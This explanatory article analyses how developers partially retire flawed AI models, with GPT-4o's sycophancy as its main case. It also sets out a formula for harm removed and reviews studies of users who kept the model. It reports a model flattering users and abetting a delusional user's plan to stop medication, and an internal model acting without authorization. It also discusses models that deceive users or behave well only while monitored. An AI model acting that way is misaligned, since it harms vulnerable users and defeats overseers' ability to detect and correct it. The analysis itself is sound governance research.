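# Partial Retirement of Flawed AI Models: Legacy Menus, API-Only Service, Researcher Access and Restricted Use

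## The options between full service and shutdown

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a language model with a people-pleasing style, from its chat app ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed the model from the app again on February 13, 2026. Other companies' software can still use it, but OpenAI plans to end that service on January 14, 2027.

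Arrangements like these are partial retirements, in which the developer withdraws a model from some users, channels or uses but keeps it running for others. Full retirement ends all outside access, although the developer may keep the model for internal use. Developers face this choice when a model already in use turns out to have a flaw, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Developers also retire sound models, usually to free computing capacity for new ones, and they follow the same steps. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's second removal, it cited improvements in newer models and the fact that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but it did not mention sycophancy.

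### Weights, snapshots and channels

A model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Withdrawing a model from customers normally leaves the weights intact. Caswell (2026) reported in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means deletion.

A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. OpenAI lists gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as separate versions of GPT-4o, while an undated name can point to different versions at different times. A flaw may affect one snapshot but not the next, so it matters which one a developer has withdrawn.

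People reach a model through two main channels, the developer's own chat app and the API. In the app, the developer chooses which models appear on the menu, adds its own instructions and filters, and knows something about each account holder. The API lets other companies' software call the model. A tutoring service or a companion app can run on it, and that product's users may never learn which model is answering them.

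Removing a model affects chat users and API customers differently. ChatGPT moves existing conversations to a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. On Anthropic's API, requests to a retired model fail, and any software that depends on the model stops working. That is one reason API customers get long warnings. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI gives at least six months for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement.

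Anthropic and OpenAI use different terms for these stages, and OpenAI's own terms vary. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's API documentation and ChatGPT notices, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

| Term | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Works, but gets no more updates and may be deprecated later | Not an official stage | An older model still on offer; in business and education workspaces an administrator must switch it on |
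| Deprecated | Works, with a recommended replacement and a retirement date | Works until an announced shutdown date | Gone from the app |
| Retired or shut down | Requests fail | No requests through the standard API | Gone from the app |

The term "deprecated" is easy to misread. In both companies' API documents, a deprecated model still runs, which is the usual meaning in software. But in its ChatGPT notices, OpenAI also calls GPT-4o deprecated after removing it.

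The last row does not always describe full retirement either. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI and keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Amazon Bedrock or the version of its service that Google manages, since those partners set their own schedules. A Claude model can therefore remain available on a partner's cloud after Anthropic removes it from its own API.

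### The toolkit of 2023

The idea of a graded set of restrictions for a model already in service comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), who wrote *Deployment corrections* at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found that testing models before release had received plenty of attention, but that there was very little public work on what to do afterwards. They drew on incident response in cybersecurity and sorted the possible restrictions into five categories.

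User-based restrictions limit who can use the model. A developer can block known offenders, or it can keep an allowlist of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it. An allowlist suits cases where the people causing harm are unknown or too numerous to block individually.

Access frequency limits cap the volume of use, for instance by setting a maximum number of prompts per hour. They slow down uses that need thousands of answers, such as mass-producing misinformation, but do not make individual answers safer.

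Capability or feature restrictions let users keep access to a model but limit what it can do. For example, a developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, so that it can no longer use the earlier parts of a long exchange.

Use-case restrictions prohibit particular applications. A developer might ban the model from high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars and penalize customers who break the rule. To do this, the developer must know who those customers are and what they have built.

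Shutdown, the fifth family, comes in degrees. The developer can pull the model from the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or destroy the system and its data.

This scheme has no separate entry for rollback to an earlier version, though O'Brien and colleagues mention it in passing. In a rollback, the developer replaces the current snapshot with an older one, so users keep a working product. This is an attractive remedy when an update introduced the flaw, but it fails when the older version has the same flaw. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer who cannot tell whether reverting would solve the problem may have to withdraw several previous versions too.

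They meant developers to combine these tools, and gave an invented example. A company raises the hourly prompt limit on its model, which makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that a political opposition is using such agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, on a list it drew up beforehand. It spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards, then raises the limit again. Without the list, the company would have had to choose between restricting emergency services and letting the agents keep running.

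### Company frameworks and law in 2025 and 2026

The large developers now publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the most severe risks of their models. These frameworks are far more detailed about whether to release a model than about how to restrict one afterwards.

Anthropic's policy on restricting released models was more specific in 2025 than it is now. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, covered models that needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once. Its leaders could approve interim measures, including blocking the model's responses or "downgrading to a less-capable model in a particular domain". Downgrading is a form of routing, in which the developer sends some requests to a different model from the one the user selected. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, Anthropic's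 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no set steps for restricting a released model, which leaves much to the company's judgment. The company promises to report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to improve a model's safety.

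In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI committed not to deploy a highly capable model until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The companion *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. Its section on incidents provides for response teams that "mitigate and contain" them, but does not list the restrictions those teams might impose.

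OpenAI's practice has been more concrete than its policies. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, after seeing unwanted behavior that its tests had missed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that the model had taken actions its users had not authorized. The company wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI could act quickly partly because no outside customer depended on the model.

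European law now also gives regulators a role. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models keep assessing risk after release. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess again. Article 93 of the Act, as quoted on myctrl.tools' *Article 93.1(c)*, covers measures to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", so restriction is a separate remedy from withdrawal. The Commission's enforcement powers, including recalls, began on August 2, 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

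### Four forms of partial retirement

In practice, developers who want to keep a flawed model in some kind of service have four main arrangements to choose from.

| Arrangement | Who keeps access | What the model can still do | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid legacy menu | Subscribers, or members of organizations that switch older models on | Nearly everything it did before | The developer |
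| API-only service | Companies and programmers with API accounts, and the users of their products | Whatever the calling software asks of it, within the developer's rules | The developer in part; the company that built the product for the rest |
| Researcher access | Approved researchers | Up to its full range, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The developer, through vetting, contracts and monitoring |
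| Limits on features or users | Everyone, or everyone outside the excluded groups | Its general work, minus the features the developer removed | The developer |

API-only service differs from the other options because it splits responsibility between the developer and whoever builds the product. The developer can still filter requests and close accounts, but the product's builder decides on age checks, warnings and limits on session length. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can identify its own paying customers far more easily than it can identify the people who use those customers' applications.

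The arrangements also overlap and follow one another. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ordinary ChatGPT menu in February 2026, business and education customers kept it until April 3, but only inside custom GPTs, the tailored assistants they had built on it. During those weeks, OpenAI limited both who could use the model in ChatGPT and which features they could use it with, while the API stayed open.

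### Matching the remedy to the flaw

Which arrangement helps depends on how the harm comes about. Sometimes the model harms the person using it, as when a sycophantic model confirms a false belief or encourages a bad decision. Vetting users for trustworthiness does not address this harm, because the user need have no ill intent. The harm depends on how many vulnerable people still talk to the model, for how long, and with what protections. Users may well enjoy these conversations, so a menu that keeps the model for those who ask for it could leave it with the people it affects most.

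In cases of misuse, the danger comes from the user, as when someone wants help writing malware. The useful restrictions are allowlists and identity checks, which establish who the user is, and filters, which stop dangerous output. Price does little to stop a determined attacker. When GPT-4o returned in August 2025, the cheapest plan that included it cost $20 a month, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

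A model may also pursue aims of its own, deceiving its users or working around controls. Vetting users offers little protection against this because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, severe harm can arise even when an approved user does everything properly. The relevant restrictions are those on the model itself, such as limits on using tools, setting its own sub-goals or acting without a person's approval. Even full retirement may not be enough, because it permits internal use, and the model that OpenAI paused in 2026 was internal. A deceptive model might also behave well for as long as it detects monitoring, so a month without incidents after a restriction is weaker evidence that the restriction worked than it would be for a sycophantic model.

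The company frameworks address misuse and misaligned models, but they give developers little guidance on sycophancy, the flaw that made GPT-4o notorious. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and separate research. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sycophancy does its damage one conversation at a time, so a model could hurt a great many people without ever causing an incident of that size.

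### Why the developer must control the weights

Every restriction described so far, short of destroying the model, is enforced by software on servers that the developer or its partner controls. That software checks the account, counts the prompts, filters the answer or passes the request to a different model. Anyone who has the weights, whether through a deliberate release, a leak or theft, can run the model on other machines without those checks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore excluded openly released models such as Llama 2 from their proposal, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them.

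Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 policy that fine-tuning would probably make safeguards easy to bypass or remove. Partners with lawful copies pose a milder version of the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to handle such partnerships carefully and to include a right to impose restrictions in their contracts, so that a customer or cloud provider cannot treat a sudden cutoff as a breach.

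Keeping control of a model also requires keeping its weights. A developer that destroys an old snapshot can never roll back to it, and outside researchers can no longer examine what went wrong. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Under such a policy, even a full retirement is reversible, which has risks as well as benefits.

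## Estimating how much harm a restriction removes

After a restriction, a flawed model goes on harming some of the people who still use it. The people who lose access usually move to another model, which has faults of its own. Anyone comparing partial with full retirement has to estimate both amounts, and three quantities are enough for a first attempt:

- f is the share of the old model's use that continues after the restriction.
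- k is the harm per unit of use among the people who stay, relative to the average for all users before the restriction.
- r is the replacement's harm rate relative to the old model's.

### The formula

Set the total harm before the restriction at 1. The people who will stay account for fk of it, and that harm continues as long as neither the model nor their habits change. The other 1 − fk fell on people who now use the replacement, which multiplies it by r. Harm after the restriction, divided by harm before, is therefore

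fk + (1 − fk)r

Under full retirement everyone moves to the replacement, and the ratio is simply r.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of use remains (f = 0.01), the people who stay suffer ten times the average harm (k = 10), and the replacement is a fifth as harmful as the old model (r = 0.2). Then fk is 0.1, and the ratio is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, compared with 0.20 for full retirement. The restriction removes 72% of the harm, which is 90% of what full retirement would remove. If k is 50 instead, the ratio rises to 0.60, and the restriction removes only half as much harm as full retirement. Both cases end 99% of use, so the harm removed can depend more on which users stay than on how many.

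A partial retirement removes (1 − fk)(1 − r) of the harm and a full one removes 1 − r, so the partial measure removes a fraction 1 − fk of what the full one would, whatever r is. The product fk is the share of the old harm that fell on the people who will stay, so a developer who can estimate that share directly does not need to estimate f and k separately. Shrinking the group that stays may accomplish little if casual users leave first and the most attached leave last, because k then rises as f falls. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% removes no more harm if k rises from 10 to 100, because fk stays at 10%.

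The value of r determines how much is at stake. When r is close to 1, neither measure removes much harm, and when it is above 1, moving people to the replacement increases harm.

The formula leaves out several things a real estimate would need. It measures total use rather than the number of users, so one person who talks to a model for six hours a day counts for more than many people who each ask it for a recipe. It assumes the old model doesn't change. If the developer adds safeguards that multiply the remaining harm by a factor s, the first term becomes fks, and partial retirement matches full retirement once s falls to r. The formula also uses the same r for everyone, though a person attached to the old model may react badly to losing it, or may switch to another company's product with a different harm rate. Because it adds up many separate harms, it is a poor guide to a flaw that could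 cause a single catastrophe.

### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o became notorious for sycophancy because of one snapshot that was in service for less than a week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

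The sycophancy came from changes to how OpenAI rewarded the model during training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its tests before release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

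The rollback brought f to zero, so the estimate depends only on r, the older version's harm rate relative to the April version's. OpenAI did not publish a figure for r.

There is reason to think r was well above zero. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested the original GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, almost a year before the April update, and placed it among the high-risk models for reinforcing delusions. OpenAI restored a later version in April 2025, so the result does not transfer exactly, but it suggests that the update worsened an existing tendency. The GPT-4o that users fought to keep in August 2025 was also not the April snapshot, so an estimate of what its retirement achieved should not use that snapshot's behavior as the starting point.

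### How much less harmful the successors are

Most published comparisons of GPT-4o with its successors imply an r between about 0.25 and 0.6, though one found no difference. Much of the spread is because the researchers measured different things on different dates.

OpenAI published its first figures with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor. A passage from the card, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive*, compares the two models' sycophancy on a fixed set of test messages and in early trials with real users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists compared an updated GPT-5 with older models on more than 1,800 answers to deliberately difficult conversations.

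Independent researchers have used other methods. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model was given a real conversation up to a certain message and wrote the next reply, which an AI judge checked for 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings for the user. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a troubled user over 20 turns, while research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues), clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers to 79 single messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones, without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written each answer.

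The last column below divides the successor's rate by GPT-4o's.

| Comparison | What it measured | Result | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophancy score on test messages | 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Sycophancy with real users | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | 0.31 and 0.25 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Undesired answers in hard cases | 39% fewer on psychosis and mania, 42% fewer on emotional reliance, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm | 0.61, 0.58 and 0.48 |
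| Moore and colleagues | Delusional behavior | 50.3% for GPT-4o, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 | 0.31 |
| Moore and colleagues | Relationship behavior, such as romantic talk | 36.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for GPT-5.4 | 0.31 |
| Moore and colleagues | Sycophancy | 35.5% for GPT-4o, about 21% for GPT-5.4 | 0.6 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Harmful behaviors per turn in the ChatGPT app | GPT-4o's rate was three times GPT-5's | 0.33 |
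| Shen and colleagues | Inappropriate answers to single messages | No difference detected between GPT-4o and paid GPT-5 | About 1 |

The last result conflicts with the others less than it seems to. Shen and colleagues ran their test on August 28 and 29, 2025, before OpenAI substantially changed how GPT-5 handles such conversations on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on a difficult set of mental-health conversations, where the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built these tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. Still, the failure rate on the mental-health set fell about tenfold in seven weeks, while the product name stayed the same.

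This matters for judging OpenAI's decisions about GPT-4o. When OpenAI brought the model back in August 2025, the alternative was the August version of GPT-5, and r for psychotic content may have been close to 1. If so, full retirement would have prevented little of that harm. By the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o again in February 2026, it had moved most users to GPT-5.2. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models the same 116-turn conversation, in which a fictional user comes to believe that reality is a simulation. As the conversation grew longer, GPT-4o tended to get worse and GPT-5.2 more careful. When the user suggested going off his medication, GPT-4o offered to help him log what he noticed without it, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. The case for keeping GPT-4o had therefore weakened considerably, even if the model had not become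 worse.

The value of r also depends on whether a displaced user moves to a free or a paid model. *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the test by Shen and colleagues, psychotic messages raised the odds of a worse rating about 26-fold in the free version of ChatGPT and about 8-fold in the paid GPT-5. A subscriber who cancels after losing an old model may end up with something less safe than the replacement the developer intended.

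Another difficulty is that most of these tests reach the models through the API, while most people use the app. Kirgis and colleagues tested both and found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app. In the app, it was also 40 times as likely to refer the user to outside help. They also found that between August and early October 2025, GPT-5's API version went from roughly ten times more harmful than helpful behavior to about the opposite. OpenAI's October update may explain that change, but the endpoint's name stayed the same. These ratios are rough because there were only 14 conversations for each model and channel, but they are still a good reason to measure r in the channel where the restriction will apply.

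Moore and colleagues had a similar problem when they reran GPT-4o on messages from real transcripts, most of which came from that model. In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies to the selected messages showed delusional behavior, compared with 50.3% in the rerun. Some drop was inevitable because the researchers had picked those passages for being harmful. They also suspect that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, or a different snapshot of the model, made the real product worse than their replay. When they put 350 more messages before the excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A short test could therefore miss much of the harm among heavy users, who are most likely to matter for k.

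### When the replacement is better at one thing and worse at another

Many of GPT-4o's defenders said that its successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten scripted user messages. The researchers ran every scenario five times each on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini, and the small next-generation model GPT-5-mini. An AI judge then scored all 2,100 responses from 1 to 10 on six measures.

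Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. Crisis detection, meaning whether the model recognized danger and reacted to it, averaged 8.41 for GPT-4o and 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. Advice safety, meaning whether the model avoided harmful or unqualified advice, was higher for GPT-4o, at 9.70 compared with 9.28 for GPT-5-mini.

Some scenarios show much larger gaps than the averages. In one, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. But when a user asked for help with panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini only 7.64.

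These scores are not harm rates, but as a crude conversion, the distance from a perfect 10 can stand for harm. r is then about 0.5 for missed crises and about 2.4 for unsafe advice, so replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini would about halve the harm from missed crises and more than double the harm from unsafe advice. A single r would be a weighted average of the two, and the weights depend on a judgment about how bad each harm is and how often it occurs. Keeman and Keeman's overall score gives crisis detection a weight of 30% and advice safety 20%, and the models did not differ significantly on it. Someone who thinks missing a suicidal crisis is far worse than giving clumsy advice on panic attacks would give crisis detection more weight, and would have a stronger case for retiring GPT-4o.

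The study has serious limits. The judge runs on a commercial platform from Keido Labs, the company Michael Keeman founded, and the researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. The user's messages were scripted and did not depend on the model's replies, so the study could not capture how flattery and false belief reinforce each other over a long conversation. The models ran through the API with a brief neutral prompt. GPT-5-mini is not the model OpenAI named as GPT-4o's successor. The results are still good evidence that r can vary by type of harm, though they only weakly support any particular value of r.

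### How many people are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users are at risk in a given week. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users for that month, which would put about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so these numbers can't be added to get a total.

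These figures estimate how many people show signs of trouble. Nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT harmed, and some would have been just as ill without it. Nicholls and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet separate the cases a chatbot caused from those it worsened or merely coincided with. OpenAI also warned that detecting such rare conversations inevitably produces false alarms, and that small changes in method could shift the results considerably. The experts it consulted agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

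These figures are uncertain, but they help in thinking about k. Suppose, for illustration, that all of a model's harm falls equally on 0.15% of its users, and that everyone uses the model the same amount. Then k is the percentage of remaining users who are in this group, divided by 0.15%. A k of 10 would mean that 1.5% of remaining users are in the group, and a k of 50 would mean 7.5%. Neither percentage seems far-fetched for people who chose a model partly for its warmth.

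A small enough f can make up for this. If f were 0.001, in line with the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o daily in January 2026, a restriction with a k of 50 would lose only 5% of the benefit of full retirement. In the extreme case where everyone who stayed was at risk, k would be about 667 and the loss would be two-thirds. But 0.1% is a share of users, so f was larger if those users talked to the model far more than average.

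### Whether vulnerable users were likelier to stay

No measurement of k for GPT-4o appears to be public. OpenAI said the people who wanted the model back were subscribers who liked its conversational style and warmth or used it for creative work, but it did not report how many showed signs of distress. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that k was above 1.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found two main motives. Some people depended on the model for their work, and others had formed a relationship with it. Dependence for work would tend to lower k and a relationship would tend to raise it, but the posts do not show how much people in either group used the model or what happened to them.

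A larger contrast comes from complaints about GPT-5 on Reddit. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that at least 30.5% of them involved emotional engagement. OpenAI's own estimate was 1.9%. The ratio of the two figures, 16, is not a sound estimate of k, because people who post complaints are not a fair sample of those who kept the old model, and emotional engagement is not the same as harm.

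The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report* covers a group closer to the people in question. Its December 2025 survey recruited respondents through the #keep4o hashtag and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Those with disabilities or health conditions reported a greater improvement in their lives from GPT-4o than those without. The respondents were self-selected and described benefits, so the survey cannot show that they suffered more harm. It does suggest that some of the people most attached to the model had particular needs, and that retirement would make them lose something not included in the formula. Among respondents who had left ChatGPT altogether, 97% gave as one reason the company's routing of some messages to other models. For them, the relevant r is that of whatever they used next.

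Two other sources suggest why k might be high. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared a psychological questionnaire with the chat histories of 168 users and found that people who were anxious in their relationships depended more on ChatGPT and engaged with it more emotionally. Luke Nicholls told 404 Media his hypothesis that the more a person likes a model and thinks of it as a being, the more its false statements may influence them. If he is right, a menu that keeps a model only for those who ask for it would disproportionately keep it for people who are susceptible to its false statements.

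A subscription price could, however, lower k for harm related to psychosis. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a summary of the study by Shen and colleagues, notes that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor. If so, the price would screen some of them out, though it wouldn't protect lonely people who can afford to subscribe.

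OpenAI could settle much of this with data it already has. It could run the classifiers behind its October estimates on the July conversations of people who went back to GPT-4o in August 2025, then compare the result with the average for all users. The comparison should use July conversations because GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model then. In later conversations, a higher rate of distress among people who stayed with GPT-4o could reflect the model's influence as well as the kind of people who chose it.

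## Keeping an old model on a menu for paying users

With a paid legacy menu, the developer makes a new model the default for everyone and moves the old one to a setting that only subscribers can open, usually until a closing date. Free users lose the old model immediately, and many subscribers will never change the default.

In January 2026, only paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model selector, and some older models required a higher plan, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). OpenAI later kept o3 and GPT-4.5 available to paying users through the model settings until fixed dates in the summer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026). A legacy menu can also preserve features. When OpenAI dropped canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from its GPT-5.5 models, subscribers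 could keep using it for a while by switching to an older model.

In the workspaces that companies and universities buy for their members, an administrator decides whether members can use older models. OpenAI describes a single switch in the workspace settings that adds any older models still available to members' menus. The company offers it for workflows that depend on an older model, and models drop off the list as their retirement periods end. Unlike an ordinary subscription, this leaves the decision to someone other than the person attached to the model, which is an advantage. But an administrator who turns the switch on for one department's reports may also open the old model to everyone else, and is unlikely to know which colleagues confide in it.

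### GPT-4o in ChatGPT, from default to removal

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that only the original ChatGPT model had been the default for longer. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default that day and removed GPT-4o for most users.

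Protests began within hours. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged them and restored GPT-4o as a legacy option for paying users. Some customers still lacked access at first. In a post collected by Lai, a user stuck on a team account without the model mourned the loss of "Solace", apparently a name for the chatbot. OpenAI later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model.

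On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o a second time. By then it had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with more personality, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI credited these changes to feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o. On February 13, it took GPT-4o off the menu, 190 days after the model had stopped being the default.

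Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it inside custom GPTs for another seven weeks, until April 3. Those GPTs then moved automatically to the closest newer model. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change because, OpenAI explained, they run on different models with a similar base.

OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days' warning of the February removal, less than it gave for several other models. The table draws on OpenAI's January notice, Thurrott's report and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements.

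| Model | Announcement | Removal from ChatGPT | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | November 2025 | February 13, 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o, second removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | November 23, 2026 | December 23, 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

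Short notice before removal is easier to defend for a flawed model than for a sound one, because every extra week on the menu prolongs the harm, though OpenAI did not give that reason.

Opposition to the model's removal persisted after its half year on the menu. Wu found that posts with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, peaked around the February removal, higher than in August. The campaign had used the time to organize, and two weeks may have been too short for people to adjust. Wu counted posts rather than people, so the peak does not prove that more users objected the second time.

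### How many people are in 0.1%

OpenAI justified the February removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but it did not say how many people that was. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), a product announcement in Japanese, gives one billion for August 2026. If the January count lay between those two, 0.1% of weekly users would be between 800,000 and 1 million people.

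The number on any one day could have been lower. OpenAI may have meant 0.1% of the people who used ChatGPT that day, which is fewer than use it in a week. If half of the weekly users opened it that day, the estimate would fall to between 400,000 and 500,000. But a person who used GPT-4o only on Sundays would be counted on just one day in seven, so the number who used it at some point in a week was probably higher than the daily figure.

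The 0.1% figure also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI apparently included free users in the total, and they had no access to the selector. The share among eligible users is 0.1% divided by the fraction of users who pay. For illustration, if 5% paid, 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day, and if 10% paid, 1% did. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more often than free users, so if OpenAI was counting daily users, the paying fraction would be higher and these shares somewhat lower.

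Some users disputed that so few people still depended on the model, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026). Even at the higher share of 2%, OpenAI's broader point holds, since nearly all subscribers were choosing something else. But those 2% went out of their way to select the model every day, so its position differs from that of a model hardly anybody wants.

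### Who wanted it back

In the largest study of the campaign, Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 public posts on X that carried the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort them into categories Wu had defined. About 57,400 posts were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. A post could count toward two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

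| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalized support and a shared history of working together | 11% |

Wu also recorded what people were asking for. Among posts that made a demand, 46% included calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% included requests to keep or restore access. In 21%, people objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available, including safety measures. Only 1% included a request for compensation or another specific remedy.

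These figures describe a campaign in which the average account posted nearly ten times. Even if every account belonged to a different GPT-4o user, the campaigners would be only about 1% of the people implied by OpenAI's 0.1%. The sorting of posts is also provisional. Wu has checked how the reasons were sorted by comparing five AI models with one human reader on 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good. The sorting of demands has not yet been checked this way.

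Lai studied a much shorter period, August 6 to 14, 2025, but two researchers read all 1,482 English posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who ran a creative business, called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others described GPT-4o as a friend, and some said it had comforted them through anxiety or depression.

Lai also examined why private disappointment turned into a public campaign. Of the 31 posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about lost choice. Expressions of grief and attachment did not rise in the same way. Thirty-one posts are too few to establish much, but the pattern is plausible. A legacy menu restores choice, so it can quiet a protest about choice even if the model harms its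 remaining users as much as before.

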